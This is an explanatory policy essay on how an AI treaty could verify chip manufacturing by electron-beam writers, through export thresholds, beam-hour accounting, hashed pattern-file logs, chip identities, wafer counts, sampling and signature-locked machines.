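For writers, the error limits apply to the average error plus three standard deviations. The entry also covers components specially designed for these machines, as well as certain masks and imprint templates. A US exporter needs a licence to send a controlled writer to China or Russia, but not to most American allies.

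The thresholds for writers follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, including Russia but not China, agree on a common list of sensitive goods. Each member enforces the list through its own laws. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) does this for the EU. It draws on the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

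These controls would be a poor definition for a treaty because they depend on accuracy and ignore speed. The American standards agency NIST has a JEOL research machine with a 2 nm spot, well inside the 15 nm limit, but a machine of this type would need weeks to write one dense layer on a full wafer. Mapper's FLX-1200 could write a layer in an hour or two, but its published overlay error of 25 nm would have put it only 2 nm inside the overlay limit. A faster but less accurate machine might not be covered. A laser writer for coarse wiring would not be covered either, because the direct-writing entry applies only to electron beams.

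A treaty should therefore add beam current and wafer size to the definition. It would also need its own reporting system, because customs records are too general. TariffLens' *The tariff classification of an Electron Beam Lithography System from Germany* (2025) reproduces a US customs ruling on the Voyager, a Raith machine suited to prototypes and small batches. The ruling put it under code 8486.20, which covers chip-making machines of all kinds, so the code alone doesn't show that an import is an electron-beam writer.

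The treaty might also restrict sales of writers more tightly than sales of chips. Notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It argue for stricter limits on chip manufacturing equipment in general than on chips. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while manufacturing equipment can keep producing chips for many more, even after its owner has left the treaty.

A government could still build its own machine. It could afford to spend what Mapper did, though controls on components and a shortage of experienced engineers would slow the work. An inventory can probably delay a home-built machine and give intelligence agencies more time to notice it.

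### What to do about research laboratories

Research laboratories complicate any inventory because they own most of the world's writers and use them for legitimate work. NIST's *NanoFab Tool* describes a second machine at the agency, made by Raith, which takes wafers up to 200 mm across and can process batches unattended. ICFO's *Electron Beam Lithography* describes two writers at that research institute, one of which takes samples up to 150 mm. Putting inspectors in every such laboratory would cost a great deal, and the inspectors would learn little about AI chips.

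A rule based on writing speed could exempt most of them. By the earlier estimates, a 10-nanoampere spot beam used for nothing else could make about five 28 nm dies a year. A hundred such machines could make about 540, or 25 H100-equivalents, but only if their owners gave up all other work and found a way to move each wafer accurately between laboratories.

A treaty could require laboratories to declare their writers and reserve continuous monitoring for machines above a set beam current. The limit should apply to the highest current the machine can deliver, because a spot beam can carry more current when it is widened. Laboratories would still have to report upgrades, and inspectors could visit a few at random. This scheme is weakest against the hybrid design, in which a spot beam writes only a few sparse layers. Its output could be about a hundred times higher, so inspectors should look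 more closely if a laboratory starts receiving batches of unfinished wafers.

### Beam-hour accounting

For faster machines, inspectors could record how long the beam has been writing and at what current. The earlier formula for writing time, rearranged, then gives the largest area the machine can have exposed:

E = I × T / D

The largest area a beam can expose is its current multiplied by its writing time, divided by the lowest dose that would work. A 10-nanoampere beam that writes for 7,008 hours, or 80 per cent of a year, delivers about 252,000 microcoulombs. At 100 µC/cm², it can expose at most 2,520 cm², enough for seven layers on a 300 mm wafer if each layer exposes half the surface. At 42 µC/cm², it could expose 17 such layers. The dose depends on the resist, so inspectors would need to know which resists the factory uses or assume a low dose.

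A multibeam machine that sweeps the wafer at constant speed has a simpler limit on its output. If it needs an hour per layer and has run for 2,000 hours, it can't have written more than 2,000 layers. Inspectors would subtract the time needed for the declared jobs and ask the operator to explain the remaining hours.

The accounts' required accuracy depends on the treaty. To exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a government needs about 12 wafers of 28 nm chips. Writing all 40 layers on each wafer takes 480 hours in total, or 7 per cent of the machine's working year. Writing only four layers on each takes 48 hours, or 0.7 per cent. Inspectors could probably spot an unexplained 480 hours, but a 48-hour gap could be hard to distinguish from calibration, repairs and failed jobs.

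Mask writers need even closer monitoring, because 400 unexplained hours could be enough to write a secret mask set that prints thousands of wafers instead of 12. Writing four secret masks to finish a registered base would take only 40 hours, or about half that on a newer machine.

The measurement also has to be trustworthy. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines or their power supplies to monitor production. An electricity meter would be a weak check on an electron-beam writer, because the source runs all the time and the machine draws power even when the beam isn't reaching the wafer. Recording the current at the wafer and the movement of the stage would be better. The inspectors would have to own and seal these sensors, since an operator could alter the machine's own readings. Inspectors would also need the pattern files, because even accurate sensors only show how much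 the machine wrote.

### A log of pattern files

A wafer writer could record the wafer's number, the time and a hash of the pattern file at the start of each job. A hash is a short number calculated from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single rectangle gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that matches. Inspectors would compare the recorded hashes with those of registered designs.

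The machine should fingerprint the layout file when it arrives, rather than the stream of instructions sent to the beams. As the machine writes, its software adjusts the pattern to fit the layer below and to correct for small errors in the beams. Two wafers with the same design therefore get slightly different streams, whose fingerprints wouldn't match. But inspectors then have to trust the software that turns the file into beam instructions, or examine it themselves.

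A complete, accurate log would show whether the machine had written only registered files. It would restore much of what the mask log provides, but inspectors would have no physical object to check against each entry. The operator might forge the log or load a second file by a route that bypasses it.

Forgery is harder if several records have to agree. Suppose the log lists 500 jobs that should have taken 500 hours, but the sealed current sensor recorded 560 hours of writing. The operator would have to account for the other 60. If the operator substitutes an unregistered pattern for a registered one, the hours might match, but the test records and the finished chips would not. Inspectors could also pick a wafer at random and check under a microscope that its pattern matches the file in the log.

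Chipmakers would object that pattern files are trade secrets. The secrets often belong to another company, because nearly all chipmakers use outside factories or packaging companies, and *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* describes much of the layout data they share as highly proprietary. A fingerprint helps protect these secrets because it doesn't reveal the layout. But this also means an inspector can't use it to determine whether the file describes a radio chip or an AI accelerator, so someone has to examine each design before it goes on the register.

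One solution is to keep that examination inside the factory. The company and the inspectors could jointly check a computer with no outside connection, load the layout onto it, and let only the verdict and the fingerprint leave the room. A small panel of reviewers might still need to see unusual designs. They would learn some secrets, but far fewer people would have access to the layouts than if every one went to an international agency.

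### When every chip has its own file

This is harder if a wafer writer gives each chip its own number in the vias, because the pattern for every wafer is then different. None of the fingerprints would match the registered one, even though the working circuits were identical. An inspector couldn't tell from the fingerprint alone whether the operator had changed a serial number or replaced the whole chip design.

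The solution is to split the file. The factory would register the common layout with a blank rectangle where each chip's identifying number goes. The machine would fingerprint the common layout separately and record the contents of each rectangle as a list of numbers. When the design is registered, reviewers would check that the rectangle is small and that its vias connect only to the circuit that reads the identifying number. Otherwise, the contents of the rectangle could change what the chip does.

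The list of numbers could then help inspectors track chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving each advanced AI chip a unique identity, possibly one physically added during production, and having makers and sellers report transfers to a registry. A chip would indicate a possible violation if it had no number, had a number that no factory had reported, or had the same number as another chip.

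Copying is the main weakness. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers won't stop someone determined to cheat. They suggest protecting a chip's identity with a secret cryptographic key or deriving it from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on random differences between chips. They think this could be ready in one to three years, though they have low confidence in most of their time estimates.

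Anyone with the file and a wafer writer can easily copy a number written by a beam. The random differences between chips aren't in the file, so circuits that measure them would give different responses on a second chip written from it. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a system that calculates each chip's identity from such circuits when it is first switched on. A central ledger records the identity and blocks any attempt to register it again. The design has to guard against an untrusted test site that reads the identity during registration and uses it for a counterfeit.

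If the treaty identified chips by simple numbers, inspectors would have to see both copies of a number to notice the duplicate. If they read a random 10 per cent of all chips, they would see both chips in only 1 per cent of duplicated pairs. They might find no duplicates if the copies were in a hidden data centre, and no identity scheme would help there until someone found the building.

### A tamper-evident record of chips already made

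Identities also matter for chips made before any treaty. The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC should publish a cryptographic commitment to its production records now, before anyone has a strong motive to alter them. The proposal depends on TSMC having kept the identities of its AI chips, which is likely but unconfirmed.

The number that manufacturers store in a chip's fuses typically records the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the chip and rebuilding part of the circuit.

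To commit to its records, TSMC calculates a fingerprint for each chip's record, joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, remains, and publishes only that. Changing any record would change the root, so nobody could later delete the records of a batch of smuggled chips without leaving evidence. To show that a particular chip was in a collection of a million, TSMC would need to reveal only that chip's record and about 20 other fingerprints.

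This would prove that the record hadn't changed since publication, but not that it was originally complete or true. nacicankaya considers a false original record unlikely, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them and persuade TSMC to cooperate. That seems reasonable for chips already made.

Direct writing leaves a gap even if TSMC keeps honest records. Chips from a secret wafer writer would never enter those records, so TSMC's commitment couldn't reveal how many existed. It could still help inspectors identify them, because a chip missing from every manufacturer's committed records would need an explanation. The same technique would also protect a wafer writer's file log. If the factory had to publish a new root every day, it couldn't rewrite last month's entries after hearing that inspectors were coming.

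Some of these records may become standard for commercial reasons. In SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), Prabhu Jayanna of AMD argues for evidence of where a chip came from, how it was built and whether anyone has altered it since. Customers and governments are already asking for this kind of assurance, so a treaty might not have to create the records from scratch.

### Counting wafers

Inspectors could also count the blank wafers that enter a factory and compare them with the finished, scrapped and unfinished wafers it can account for. MIRI suggests video cameras and spot checks in which inspectors count components at different stages of production and confirm that the factory has disposed of defective ones. Counting wafers would work whether the factory writes patterns directly or prints them with masks, because both methods start with a blank wafer.

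Wafer counts show how much a factory has made but are less useful for showing what is on each wafer. A cheating factory could report unregistered wafers as scrap, so inspectors would want to see the scrap destroyed.

Comparing wafer counts with the lithography records would be a stronger check. Each time a factory coats a wafer with resist, there should be a matching exposure on a scanner or a declared writer. One hidden machine writing a layer an hour would leave about 7,000 coatings a year without a match. That is 0.35 per cent of the coatings in a factory that puts 40 layers on each of 50,000 wafers a year. If the factory stripped or tested 1 per cent of its coatings before exposure, it would have 20,000 legitimate mismatches, and inspectors looking only at annual totals could easily miss the other 7,000.

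The histories of individual wafers are more revealing. A wafer written entirely on a hidden machine has 40 coatings without recorded exposures and ends up as chips, while a test wafer might have a few and never becomes a product. The factory could falsify the histories, but it would have to make them match the camera footage, the chemicals it used and the chips leaving the building.

### Sampling and imaging

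If the records can't be trusted, inspectors can examine the chips themselves. For the special processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand, including detailed imaging of some of them. If each item has a chance p of selection and n of them break the rules, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

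If there are a thousand bad devices and inspectors sample one device in every thousand, P is 63 per cent. The same formula applies to wafers. The table assumes that the unregistered wafers pass through the inspected factory and that an examination always identifies them.

| Unregistered wafers | Chance of detection, 1 in 1,000 sampled | Chance of detection, 1 in 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 12, just over the 16 H100-equivalent limit | 1.2% | 11% |
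| 175, one machine's annual output of whole chips | 16% | 83% |
| 1,752, one machine's annual output of hybrids | 83% | Almost 100% |

Sampling would probably catch a year of hybrid production but not a dozen wafers. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 12 such wafers, inspectors would have to examine more than a fifth of everything the factory made. They would also have to take their samples from wafers on the production line, because a factory that chose which chips to present could leave out the unregistered ones.

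According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors could check a chip's specifications approximately by comparing it with a known chip, or precisely by removing its layers one at a time and scanning them. The precise method takes longer, which is a concern because modern chips can have up to 100 layers. A full scan destroys the chip and exposes its design, so it raises the same worry about trade secrets as handing over the file.

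*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) suggests screening chips for tampering with a quick automated test that looks for unusual patterns in their power use. Only a few chips then go on to X-ray imaging or delayering, which are too slow and expensive to use on every chip. A treaty could use a similar sequence, although the first test would need a genuine registered chip for comparison. That test would be better at finding an accelerator disguised as another product than at working out what an unfamiliar chip does.

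Inspectors might catch a substituted pattern earlier by examining wafers during production. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented method for detecting swapped or added masks. The method builds three-dimensional images of the chip from the design file and compares them with images built from the factory's measurements. It should also work for layers made without a mask, because it examines the pattern on the wafer. But the measurements come from the factory's equipment, so inspectors would have to verify some of them independently.

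### Locking the machine to approved designs

Aarne and Petrie also suggest preventing violations instead of detecting them. In the factory that makes their rule-enforcing processors, they would lock manufacturing equipment to one approved design where feasible. Changing the design on a locked machine would require authorisation from a representative of the international body in charge.

They don't apply the idea to wafer writers, but it suits these machines unusually well because the pattern arrives as a file. Reviewers would approve a layout and add a digital signature, a code that only they can produce but the machine can check. The machine would reject any file without a valid signature. A scanner is harder to lock this way because it would have to recognise a physical mask, and someone could put an approved label on a different mask.

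If it worked, the lock would provide stronger evidence than a log, because it would keep unregistered patterns from ever reaching the wafer. But the party it is meant to restrain owns the machine. With years of access, that party's engineers could try to replace the computer that checks signatures or send instructions straight to the beams. The same caution seems right for wafer writers as for a similar scheme in which AI chips need a renewable licence to operate. Scher and Thiergart consider that scheme very unlikely to be secure against governments on current chips, though they think security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might make it effective.

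A lock would also get in the way of changing patterns quickly, which is the main reason people buy these machines. A laboratory or prototype maker may change its pattern several times a day and can't wait for an international committee to approve each one. The lock could limit writing time instead. Scher and Thiergart's licence for chips could expire after a fixed amount of computation or time, and a wafer writer's licence could expire after a fixed number of beam hours. An operator who wanted more would have to account for the hours already used. This would allow experiments while making it difficult to write several hundred full wafers unnoticed.

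### Which checks belong on which machines

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to verify chip production from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique offers enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips and processes where a successful attack would do the most harm. It also recommends verification by neutral third parties and data-sharing methods that protect commercial secrets.

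Their threat model concerns the integrity of chips in general, but the same approach makes sense for direct writing. Mask writers and high-current wafer writers would need sealed sensors, file logs and frequent visits, because a short period of unexplained use could yield many chips. For a low-current research machine, a declaration and an occasional visit could be enough. Factories that use a wafer writer only for identity codes would need an intermediate level of monitoring, enough to show that a machine meant to write a few vias per chip hadn't been used to write whole layers at night.

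The layers have to be independent to be worth the cost. If a file log, a beam-hour total and a wafer history come from the factory's own computers, they could all be false in the same way. A sensor that inspectors own, a sample they choose and a production record the factory has already committed to would be much harder to falsify together. None of these would detect an undeclared production line, and to find one, inspectors would depend on suppliers, informants and intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.
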